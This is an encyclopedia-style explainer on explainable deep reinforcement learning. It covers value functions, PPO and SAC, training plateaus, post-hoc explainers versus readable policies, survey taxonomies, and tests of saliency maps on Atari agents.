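# Explainable deep reinforcement learning: what it is, and whether explanations can improve agents

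## Deep reinforcement learning and why its agents are hard to explain

Explainable deep reinforcement learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of trained agents understandable to people. These agents are programs that have learned a task by trial and error, such as playing a game or making a simulated robot walk. They choose their actions with a neural network whose workings people can't read directly. The most common approach is to apply a separate explanation method to an agent after training. Some explanations are meant to help users decide whether to trust an agent, and others to help developers find its faults. In recent years, several research groups have also tried to use explanations to improve the agents' performance.

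### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, through rewards. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a physics simulator or a real road. At each time step it receives a description of its current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A full run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game of chess, is called an episode. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, whereas in supervised learning a program learns from examples that include the right answer, such as labeled photographs.

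An agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may give a single action for each state or a probability for each possible action. Researchers describe this setup as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, the rewards, the distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many agents see only part of the state. For example, a robot in a maze sees only the walls in front of it.

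Training aims at a high return, the total reward from a given moment onwards, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount keeps this sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours policies that succeed quickly. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

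Three quantities recur in almost every method for explaining or improving an agent:

- The value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

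All three belong to a particular policy. When the policy changes, they change too.

A corridor of four cells illustrates these ideas. At each step the agent moves left or right, but a step left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the agent has learned nothing yet and chooses left or right with equal probability at every step.

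| Cell | V | Q(right) | Q(left) | A(right) | A(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | 0.472 | 0.386 | +0.043 | −0.043 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.662 | 0.386 | +0.138 | −0.138 |
| 3 | 0.736 | 1.000 | 0.472 | +0.264 | −0.264 |

From cell 2, a step right earns no immediate reward but puts the agent in cell 3, where the value is 0.736, so Q(right) is 0.9 × 0.736 = 0.662. A step left leads to cell 1, so Q(left) is 0.9 × 0.429 = 0.386. The coin makes both steps equally likely, so V is the average of the two Q-values, 0.524. Stepping right therefore has an advantage of +0.138 and stepping left has one of −0.138. A learning algorithm can use these advantages to make right steps more likely and left steps less likely. If it does this in every cell until the agent always steps right, the values of the three cells rise to 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The advantage of stepping right then falls to zero, because the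 policy already does it, while a step left from cell 2 has an advantage of −0.171.

The choice of action also matters more in cell 3 than in cell 1, since the gap between the two Q columns is about six times as large there. Several explanation methods search for critical states, in which the choice of action strongly affects the return.

### What the neural network adds

The corridor needs a table with only three rows, but no table could list every possible camera image or game screen. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes the state as input and outputs an action, action probabilities or estimates of Q. Training adjusts the weights. Because the same weights are used for every state, the agent can also act in states it didn't encounter in training.

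A deep network does not store its policy in a form that people can inspect, even when the network is small. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots using a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The connections between those two layers alone have 4,096 weights, and none of them stands for a rule such as "lean forward when the front leg lifts". In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) describe this opacity as a serious barrier to using such agents in healthcare and autonomous driving, where people need to check a decision before they rely on it.

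Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced, is one of two training algorithms that come up often in this field. It lets the agent act for a while with its current policy, estimates the advantage of each action it took, and then makes the better actions more likely. It is called "proximal" because it discourages large changes to the policy in each update. With the usual setting, the algorithm gains nothing by moving an action's probability more than 20 per cent from its old value in the direction that the advantage favours. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this restriction and −0.39 without it.

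PPO discards its data after each round of updates and collects new episodes. Soft actor-critic (SAC), introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs less interaction with the environment. It also adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the agent learns to succeed while keeping its behaviour as varied as the task allows. Both algorithms train an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. A developer with a PPO or SAC agent therefore usually also has estimates of V or Q, which predict how well the agent will do but don't show why.

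### Why an agent is harder to explain than an image classifier

Much of the earlier explanation research dealt with classifiers, networks that identify what is in an image. An agent is similar in that it also takes in numbers and outputs a decision. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that general-purpose explanation methods carry over to agents for this reason. For instance, a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output, works on a game screen as it does on a photograph, but it leaves out everything beyond the current input.

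The first difficulty is that an agent's action may help or do harm many steps later, whereas a classifier's answer is right or wrong immediately. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that important actions may bring no reward of their own, because learning passes the credit for a later reward back to the steps that led to it. In the corridor, the move from cell 1 to cell 2 brings no reward but is still the right move. The trained policy contains the resulting preference for one action over another, but no record of how that preference arose.

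An agent's behaviour determines which states it meets, whereas a classifier's test images stay the same however well it performs. An agent that always turns left at the first junction will never produce data about the road to the right. Explanations based on recorded episodes share this limit. Cheng, Yu and Xing criticise several such methods for poorly measuring the importance of states missing from the recordings. The problem is more serious when the goal is to improve the agent, since a better policy may have to go through states that the current one never visits.

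Some actions make sense only as part of a plan. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. Some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. If someone asks why the agent moved right, one good answer is that it had already picked up the blue key. Another is that it was heading for the blue lock. A third is that the route across the ice is faster, and the agent's training put speed above safety. A picture that highlights the squares near the agent would show none of these reasons.

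Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, built a scenario in which an explanation of a single moment fails. Their agent recommends signal phases at a simulated four-way junction, and its sensors detect traffic only near the stop line. They blocked the northbound lane for ten minutes with a stationary vehicle beyond the sensors' range. A queue grew there while the agent's input still showed light traffic. SHAP, a standard method that divides the credit for a decision among the input features, then explained a decision that looked reasonable. Their alternative simulates a few steps ahead for each likely action, and during the blockage it advised the human operator to override the agent and switch to another phase. This is one staged scenario, and they have not yet tested the explanations on operators. It also combines a problem with the explanation and a problem with the sensors,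 which cannot detect the queue at all. But it shows that an explanation can be accurate about the agent's input and still miss what is wrong with the decision.

### Training bottlenecks

Agents often stop improving long before they perform well. In *RICE*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) call this a training bottleneck, where more training brings no progress and the agent still makes common mistakes or fails to reach the final goal. In *UTILITY*, Liu and Zhu also start by observing that trained agents are often far from optimal.

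One cause is a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a very different policy would do much better. For many kinds of policy, methods that climb towards higher return by small steps provably reach a local optimum, but not necessarily the best one. For example, the corridor could have a side door at the left end, so that a step left from cell 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. An agent that starts in cell 1 and always steps right collects a return of 0.81. But if the agent found the door early in training and now always steps left, the values of cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. A single step right then has an advantage of 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.095 from cell 1 and −0.086 from cell 2, so the algorithm discourages both. A step right has a positive advantage, +0.595, only in cell 3, which the agent almost never reaches. Sparse rewards, which are zero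 nearly everywhere, make such traps more likely, because the agent seldom receives any sign that a better policy exists.

If the developer can start the simulator in cell 3 and let the agent practise from there, the agent will soon discover the larger reward. But somebody has to know to start there, and in a game with millions of possible states, the right starting point is hard to find. An explanation might identify it, which is the main reason to hope that explanations could improve agents and not merely describe them.

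The other options are expensive or uncertain. A developer can start again with a different algorithm, but Cheng, Wu and colleagues note that AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained for more than a month on specialised chips, and that retraining an agent of that level can cost millions of dollars. A developer can also train the agent for longer, but Cheng, Yu and Xing argue that this is often not enough because nobody knows the root causes of the agent's errors.

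Learning can also plateau for reasons other than a trap like the corridor's. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) list several in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*. The network may gradually lose its ability to learn, or the agent may explore too little. Their experiments suggest that PPO can also stall because it changes the policy too much based on too little data, so the policy keeps moving around a good solution without settling on it. They trained agents to control 512 different simulated robot bodies and waited until progress stopped. When they then kept each new policy closer to its predecessors, learning resumed immediately. In Kinetix, a demanding set of physics puzzles, standard versions of PPO stalled after fewer than ten billion steps, while a version that ran more than a million copies of the environment in parallel kept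 improving up to a trillion steps.

These results complicate a claim in *RICE*, where Cheng and colleagues argue that further training alone cannot free an agent from a local optimum. That is plausible for the agent stuck at the side door, but the stalled robot controllers needed only a different training setting. Both cases produce a flat curve of returns, but the agent at the side door needs to practise in states that it avoids, while the controllers need smaller or better-informed updates. A developer who cannot tell the two cases apart may spend weeks on the wrong repair. Similarly, if an agent improves after an explanation-guided repair, an experimenter may not know whether the explanation helped or whether the repair also changed the training settings or starting states in a way that would have helped anyway.

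## A trained policy plus a separate explainer: the definition and its rivals

The most common approach pairs a trained agent with a separate method that explains it, written (π, E). The agent π is a deep policy with fixed weights. The explainer E takes some form of access to π and its episodes and returns an explanation for an audience, such as a highlighted picture, a sentence, a list of important time steps or a small decision tree. The explainer does not change how the agent acts. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning they come after training.

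Pairing a trained policy with a separate explainer is a working convention, not a standard definition, but several papers express the same idea. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes an opaque model trained for high performance and a separate method that interprets its behaviour afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) defines post-hoc interpretability as creating an additional model to explain an existing one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) adds that such methods leave the policy unmodified and so suit any kind of decision-making agent.

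Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms*, come close to a formal version of the definition. Their setting has an actor (the agent), an observer who expects certain actions from it, and an explainer. They write the problem as ⟨M, A, π̃, T⟩, where M is the environment, A is the learning algorithm that gives the actor its policy, π̃ is the policy the observer anticipates in at least some states, and T is a set of allowed changes to the environment. The explainer looks for changes that would make the actor behave as the observer anticipated. In their example, the observer expects a taxi to drive straight to its passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. The explainer lets the taxi pass through walls and retrains it, but the detour remains. When the explainer then removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi again, it drives straight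 to the passenger, so the likely explanation is that the observer didn't know the taxi needed fuel.

The audience belongs in the definition because an explanation that helps one person may be useless to another. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet et al., 2020) lists domain experts, people affected by the decisions, developers, executives and regulators, each with different purposes. Gajcin and Dusparic rate saliency maps as suitable for developers and experts, and summaries of an agent's behaviour as suitable for everyone. Length can also make an explanation useless. *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) discusses a method that describes a policy in ordinary language as a list of conditions, but on larger problems the list becomes too long to make sense.

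When the aim is to improve an agent, an explanation may be for a training algorithm rather than a person. The algorithm can use a list of critical time steps that nobody ever reads. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) ties explainability to people, who should be able to understand the agent's decisions and predict its behaviour. By that standard, such a list hardly counts as an explanation, even if it raises the agent's return.

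### What follows from keeping the explainer separate

A separate explainer can be wrong about its policy, π, because nothing guarantees that its account matches π, so researchers have to measure the explanation's fidelity. Qing and colleagues describe two ways to do this. If the explanation is itself a policy, such as a decision tree, researchers can measure how far its actions differ from those of π. If the explanation singles out important states, they can change the agent's actions in those states and measure how much the return changes. Neither method tests whether people find the explanation convincing, and a convincing explanation may have low fidelity. Milani and colleagues raise this concern about systems that learn to justify an agent's actions from examples written by people. The generated explanations may sound plausible and increase trust without any connection to how the agent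 decides.

The definition should also state how much access the explainer has to the policy. Suppose an agent in the corridor leaves by the side door whenever it starts in cell 1, but would step right if placed in cell 3. Its recorded episodes contain only cell 1. An explainer that works from recordings might report that the agent always steps left. One that can query the policy could test cell 3 and find the exception. One that also has the weights can calculate how a small change in the input would alter the action probabilities. Gradient-based saliency maps need the weights, while perturbation-based ones, which alter the input and observe the output, need only queries.

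Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes f(θ) for the information an explainer takes from a policy with weights θ, and describes f as a "window" onto the agent. This information may be Q-values, the importance of each input feature, sample runs or the raw weights. The method in Topin and Veloso's *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) needs the policy, a learned value function and a set of recorded transitions. The taxi's explainer doesn't need the weights, but it must be able to retrain the taxi in altered environments, which may take far more computation.

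An explanation also holds for only one version of the policy. If a developer lets the corridor agent practise from cell 3 and it learns to walk right from the start, the explanation "it leaves by the side door" is no longer true. The developer can run the explainer again, but an explainer that is itself a trained model may need retraining too. This matters a great deal for refinement, which deliberately changes π. A second round of repairs based on the first explanation may target a fault that no longer exists. A steady return doesn't guarantee that the explanation still holds, because a policy can change its strategy and still earn the same reward. Veronese and colleagues address this by extracting logic rules from an agent at different stages of training and measuring how much the rule sets differ in form and meaning.

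Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, wanted to show which outcome an agent is trying to achieve with an action. They prove that no general post-hoc method can do this for standard reinforcement learning, so the developer has to collect the information while the agent learns. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, for example, an action value of 0.81 could stand for a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later or an immediate reward of 0.81, and you can't tell which from the value alone. Running the agent in a simulator shows what actually happens next, but not which outcome the agent's estimate was based on.

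Reward decomposition also needs preparation. Before training, the designer splits the reward into meaningful types, and the agent learns a separate action value for each:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

For a walking robot, an action worth 5 in total might be worth 8 for speed and −3 for energy use. This breakdown is a useful explanation, but nobody can read it from an ordinary agent, which learns only the total.

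### Local and global explanations, and five ways to sort them

A local explanation concerns one decision, such as why a car braked at a particular moment, while a global explanation concerns the whole policy, such as the conditions under which the car brakes. Topin and Veloso argue that a supervisor needs a global explanation to judge the agent's overall competence. Their abstract policy graph provides one by merging many similar states into a few abstract ones and showing how the agent moves between them.

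The main rival to the pair definition is broader. It also includes intrinsic interpretability, where the policy itself is a small decision tree, a set of rules or a short formula that people can read directly. No separate explainer is necessary. Heuillet and colleagues divide the whole field along this line, into transparent algorithms and post-hoc explanations. Later surveys also include readable policies but organise the field by what a method explains. Cheng, Yu and Xing use four levels:

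- Feature-level methods find the parts of an observation that most influence the agent's action.
- State-level methods find the time steps that most affect the return.
- Dataset-level methods find the training experiences that most shaped the policy. One way is to estimate how the weights would change without a given experience.
- Model-level methods build readable policies or extract readable rules from existing ones.

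This division is practical for improving an agent because each level points to a different thing a developer could change: the observations, the moments the agent practises from, the training data or the policy's own rules.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. Saulières proposes classifying methods by what they explain and how they explain it. The survey first appeared in July 2025 with the subtitle *Targets, Methods and Needs*.

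| Survey | Main groups |
|---|---|
| Heuillet and colleagues | Transparent algorithms; post-hoc explanations |
| Milani and colleagues | Feature importance; learning process and environment; long-term behaviour |
| Qing and colleagues | Agent model; reward; state; task |
| Cheng, Yu and Xing | Feature; state; dataset; model |
| Saulières | Whole policy; sequence of interactions; single action |

The disagreement is partly about whether categories from the rest of machine learning suit agents. Qing and colleagues object that dividing methods into intrinsic and post-hoc leaves out what sets reinforcement learning apart, such as rewards. They also criticise Milani and colleagues' categories for overlapping, since a policy written as a program could belong under feature importance or long-term behaviour.

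The vocabulary is also unsettled. Qing and colleagues report that many authors use "interpretability" for models that people can read directly and "explainability" for producing explanations for users. Vouros instead uses "interpretation" for the content that a readable model provides and "explanation" for the form in which a user sees it, such as text or a picture. A deep agent with a readable model attached could therefore count as interpretable in Vouros's sense but not in the first. Saulières uses "explanation" for both approaches and admits that this stretches the word.

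### Borderline cases

A decision tree distilled from a network is the hardest case to classify. To make one, a researcher runs the trained agent, records its states and actions, and trains a tree to predict the action from the state. VIPER, a well-known method of this kind, gives more weight to states where a mistake could lose a lot of expected return, measured by V(s) minus the lowest Q-value in that state. For a corridor agent that always steps right, with no side door, the gap is 0.19 in cell 3 and 0.081 in cell 1, so cell 3 gets more weight. Milani and colleagues treat VIPER as a post-hoc conversion and point out that "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy", but Qing and colleagues classify it among self-explainable agents.

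Both can be right, depending on which policy acts. If the network still chooses the actions and the tree only describes it, the tree is an explainer and can be wrong. If the tree chooses the actions, it is a readable policy, and its fidelity to the old network matters much less than its return. The tree may have weaknesses in either role, because it has learned only from states the network visited. The logic rules of Veronese and colleagues are an explainer. They come from records of an agent's behaviour, and one of the accompanying measures is how well the rules match what the agent does.

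Researchers disagree even more about how to classify attention. An attention mechanism is a part of the network that gives some parts of the input more weight than others, and researchers can display those weights as a map. Heuillet and colleagues put an attention-based agent among the transparent algorithms, Qing and colleagues count attention maps as post-hoc explanations, and Cheng, Yu and Xing list them at the feature level. Under the pair definition, an agent with built-in attention is a partly readable policy, because the weights belong to π and the developer chose to include them before training. However, the rest of the network is as opaque as before, so a map of the weights doesn't explain how the agent turns the highlighted regions into an action. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) notes that simple surrogates, the separate models that imitate a policy, may lack the capacity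 to represent it, which is a reason to insert an explanation model into the policy itself.

A model that predicts the agent's return is easier to classify. EDGE, a 2021 method, learns from recorded episodes which time steps contribute most to the final reward. It is separate from the policy and comes after training, so it fits the definition. But it models the connection between an episode and its result rather than the agent's choice of action. It might correctly identify the step that decided a game without showing why the agent acted as it did there. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know where to start repairs.

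### Should the policy itself be readable?

The argument for readable policies is that they avoid the weaknesses of pairing a policy with a separate explainer. A small decision tree is its own explanation, so nobody has to check whether the policy and the explanation agree. A developer can also correct a bad branch directly, and the explanation changes with it. Vouros cites a conjecture by Rudin and colleagues that opaque models are generally unnecessary, because a well-designed readable model of similar accuracy probably exists. He agrees that nobody should assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but adds that a deep reinforcement learning method may combine several models, such as a policy and a model of the reward, whose errors affect one another.

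The usual objection to readable policies is that they perform worse. Finkelstein and colleagues regard this trade-off as a major challenge, since a more complex decision procedure is more powerful but harder to understand. Milani and colleagues describe decision trees with soft, gradual splits that can be trained like neural networks, but converting such a tree into an ordinary one makes it perform worse. Ordinary trees also test one variable at a time, so a rule such as "brake if the distance is less than twice the speed" is short as a formula but needs a long series of splits in a tree, and a tree with thousands of branches is hard to read.

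Heuillet and colleagues are more optimistic. They report that transparent agents mostly match the best performance on the specific tasks they were built for. But the works they cite include an attention-based network for StarCraft II and another deep method for teams of agents. Those results show that a deep network can gain some readable parts without losing performance, not that a small tree could do the same job.

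The other reply is that designing a readable policy is an option only at the start of a project, so it doesn't help someone who has a trained network and wants to know why it fails. Starting again may cost too much. Refinement always begins with a trained agent, so most attempts to improve agents through explanations use a separate explainer, despite the doubts about its fidelity.

### Behaviours, causal graphs and trade-offs

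Most post-hoc research has explained either single actions or whole policies. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combined three surveys and counted 192 papers about policies, 105 about actions, and only 11 about questions within a single episode, such as which time steps were critical. That small group matters here because at least four of the five automatic refinement methods that Cheng, Yu and Xing list depend on critical time steps.

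Rachum and colleagues argue that none of this work lets a user ask about a behaviour, by which they mean a pattern of actions across many episodes. They imagine a music service that answers one request in ten with the same song. No single choice of the song needs an explanation. The frequency does. They therefore define a behaviour measure as any function that gives a policy a number:

m : Π → ℝ

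Π is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. An explainer in their sense takes an environment, a policy π and any such measure m, and explains why m(π) is high or low. This definition is very close to the pair (π, E), but it makes the user's question explicit.

Their example is a simulated car on a four-lane highway. It loses 1 point for a collision and can earn up to 0.4 per step for speed and 0.1 for keeping right. Early in training the car learned to survive by slowing down and staying in the right-hand lane. After about four million steps it began to drive faster and had more collisions, because the extra speed was worth more than the crashes cost. To measure this, Rachum and colleagues picked six situations in which the car had crashed within two steps, and averaged the probabilities of the actions that led to the crashes:

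m(π) = (1/6) · [π(a₁ | o₁) + … + π(a₆ | o₆)]

where oᵢ is what the car observed in situation i and aᵢ is the action that preceded the crash. The measure requires no new driving, only the policy's probabilities. A developer could therefore calculate it before and after a repair to see whether the behaviour has weakened, even though any explanation of the old policy would be out of date. The difficulty lies in choosing the situations. A measure of overtaking based on cars 20 metres ahead would miss a policy that overtakes at 10 metres. Rachum and colleagues haven't built an explainer for such measures. They describe how three existing methods could be adapted.

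*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains an agent's strategy with a graph of causes and effects. The method was tested mainly on MicroRTS, a simplified war game in which two players gather resources and produce units. Experts first choose quantities that people understand, such as the number of barracks on each side. For every pair of quantities, the program uses recorded games to estimate how much a change in one would alter the other, holding the rest constant. It draws an arrow only if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates for that pair have the same sign. The graph can be global, covering the agent's games, or local, covering a single position. In one position, the local graph indicated that the blue player's ranged units would reduce the number of heavy red units, and a few steps later a new ranged unit destroyed one.

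Zhang and colleagues tested the local graphs' fidelity by using them to predict the agents' actions. The graphs were 86.0 per cent accurate in a small version of MicroRTS, against 80.3 for a decision tree. In CartPole, a simple balancing task, the tree did better, with 94.1 against 91.4. In a study with eight experienced players, all eight predictions made with the local graphs were correct, compared with four of eight made with SHAP values. However, only one of the two groups could look at earlier positions, and Zhang and colleagues present the study as exploratory. They also say that the graphs describe the agents' behaviour, not the network's internal reasoning. Some arrows may describe the game more than the agent. For example, an arrow from barracks to light units partly reflects the rule that only barracks can produce them.

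Rajapakse and colleagues use a method called TREX to explain how agents trade off objectives. Each agent balances its objectives according to a given preference, such as equal weight for speed and energy saving. TREX records the agent's episodes, cuts them into segments of 20 steps and groups similar segments. It then trains one smaller policy to imitate the agent from all the segments, and others that each leave out one group. The differences in return between the first policy and the others indicate what each group contributes.

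For a simulated running robot with equal preferences, leaving out a group of short, slow hops raised the return for speed by 34 per cent and lowered the return for energy saving by 15 per cent. Leaving out a group of longer strides lowered the return for speed by 29 per cent and raised the return for energy saving by 11 per cent. So the robot seems to balance its objectives by mixing the two gaits. But these figures come from the imitators, which don't always match the original agent. For a simulated swimmer with equal preferences, the policy trained on all the segments scored 100 for speed, while the original scored 130. Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also give a single figure for each policy, with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

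## Saliency maps for Atari agents: do they show what the agent uses?

The most common explanation for agents that learn from images is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that influence the agent. Much of the research on these maps uses games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The games are simple enough that a person can guess what a good player needs to watch, such as the ball in Pong. A map that matches this guess looks convincing but may still be wrong about what the agent uses.

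### How a blur becomes a map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make a map by damaging the picture a little at a time. They take one frame of the game, blur a small patch, run the policy on the altered frame and measure how much its output changes. Then they restore the patch and blur the next one, until they have covered the frame. The blurred frame for a patch centred on pixel (i, j) is

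I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at (i, j) and fades to 0 around it, so the blurred copy replaces the original only near that point. A grey square would also hide the patch, but it would add edges that were not there before. A blur mostly removes information about where things are. The saliency of the patch is

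S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

where π_u gives the policy's logits, the raw scores (one per action) that the network converts into action probabilities. To get S, one subtracts the new logits from the old, squares the differences, adds them up and halves the total. The same calculation with the critic's value estimate gives a second map, of what matters to the agent's prediction of its return. Greydanus and colleagues blur around every fifth pixel, so an 80 × 80 frame takes 256 altered frames.

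Suppose an agent can move left, stay or move right, and its logits for the current frame are 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Blurred patch | Logits (left, stay, right) | S | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 0.5, 2.0 | – | 0.63 |
| Ball | 1.8, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Paddle | 1.2, 0.5, 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Score display | 1.6, 1.1, 2.6 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

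For the ball, the differences are −0.8, 0 and 1.0, so S is ½ × (0.64 + 0 + 1.00) = 0.82. The ball is the brightest patch on the map, and blurring it changes what the agent would do. The score display comes second, well ahead of the paddle. But blurring the score display raises all three logits by 0.6, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the agent's behavior stays the same. The formula can therefore mark a patch that has no effect on the action. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

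Gradient-based maps, the main alternative, calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. This takes one backward pass through the network instead of 256 runs. Greydanus and colleagues found these maps hard to read, and suggested the reason is that the gradient may point towards changes that no real game frame could contain.

### What the maps seemed to reveal

Greydanus and colleagues first studied three agents that played better than people. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent in more than 95 per cent of games, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From the videos, they assumed the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high. But the maps showed little saliency except on the agent's own paddle, even while the ball was approaching, so they concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked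 against this predictable opponent. In Space Invaders, the maps suggested that the agent picked out individual aliens before shooting. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, part of the wall became salient when the agent began to dig a tunnel through it.

The maps also suggested why some agents played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several half-trained agents seemed to follow the changing look of the corridors and ignore the ghosts, so Greydanus and colleagues checked the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. They propose using such insights to guide agents in future work, but they did not change the reward and retrain the agent.

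In their best-controlled experiment, Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness indicated the action that a strong expert agent preferred. One group of agents learned to imitate the expert with these hints, while a control group saw random values in the same place. Both groups reached human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the two groups, highlighting the hint pixels only for the agents that could use them.

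They then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each group, and asked which had the more robust strategy. After the plain videos, 11 students correctly chose the control agent and 15 chose the one that relied on hints. After the same videos with saliency maps, 18 chose correctly and 8 wrongly. Each time, five couldn't tell. Some of the improvement may come from a second look, because every student saw the maps second and no group watched the plain videos twice. The shortcut was also easy to spot, since it sat in a fixed place and had no role in the game. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they could do so only because they had added the hints themselves.

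### Turning a map into a claim that can fail

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, not just a description of where it was focusing, but only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of those three, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent ignored the pellet and made its usual moves. Some of the other claims could hardly be tested this way, such as one paper's report that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

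Atrey and colleagues propose that researchers write each claim in a fixed form: an object is salient, so the agent has learned a representation, which results in a behaviour. An experimenter can then change the game and check whether the saliency and the behaviour respond as the claim predicts. The experimenter should change the game's state, such as the position of a wall, rather than blur pixels, because blurring creates frames the game would never produce. Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on agents they had trained, using ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games whose state researchers can edit.

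The claim about Breakout was that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and aims at it. If so, the tunnel should stay about equally salient when the whole wall shifts sideways. Instead, its saliency weakened when Atrey and colleagues moved the wall to the left and grew when they moved it to the right. Mirroring the bricks, or the whole scene, didn't preserve the pattern either. The saliency depended heavily on where the tunnel was, so it is poor evidence that the agent has a general concept of tunnels.

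The other two claims concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes altered the reward the agent collected, usually because the agent died earlier, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to its original pattern. Across three types of saliency map, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from only −0.10 to 0.29.

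Finally, enemies in Amidar looked more salient when they were near the player, as if the agent were watching for danger. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the enemies' salience in the blur-based maps correlated weakly with their distance from the player, at between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations lay between −0.13 and 0.13, so distance was not what made an enemy salient.

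These results refute the step from "this object lights up" to "the agent understands this object and acts on it", but they don't show that the maps are meaningless. The score experiment partly supports the map, since the agent played differently when the score changed and so was using those pixels somehow, though the map couldn't show how. The results also don't disprove what Greydanus and colleagues wrote about their own agents, which had a different design with a memory of earlier frames. The Breakout test measured saliency and not where the ball went, so the agent may have aimed at the shifted tunnel anyway. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses, which other experiments must then test.

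### Better maps and better tests

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) replaced manual inspection with automatic tests of five methods on four games. One test scrambles the network's weights layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A faithful map should change a lot, because the agent has lost what it learned. The blur-based maps changed little when they scrambled the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the decision. They traced the problem to the saliency formula, which adds up changes across all actions. When they counted only changes for the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the weights.

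This problem resembles the one with the score display in the example above. The agents in this study output Q-values, and a change that raises every Q-value equally doesn't affect which action has the highest value. SARFA, a method from *Explain Your Move* (2019), therefore measures changes specific to the chosen action. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected marked the in-game score as relevant, while maps from all the other methods regularly did.

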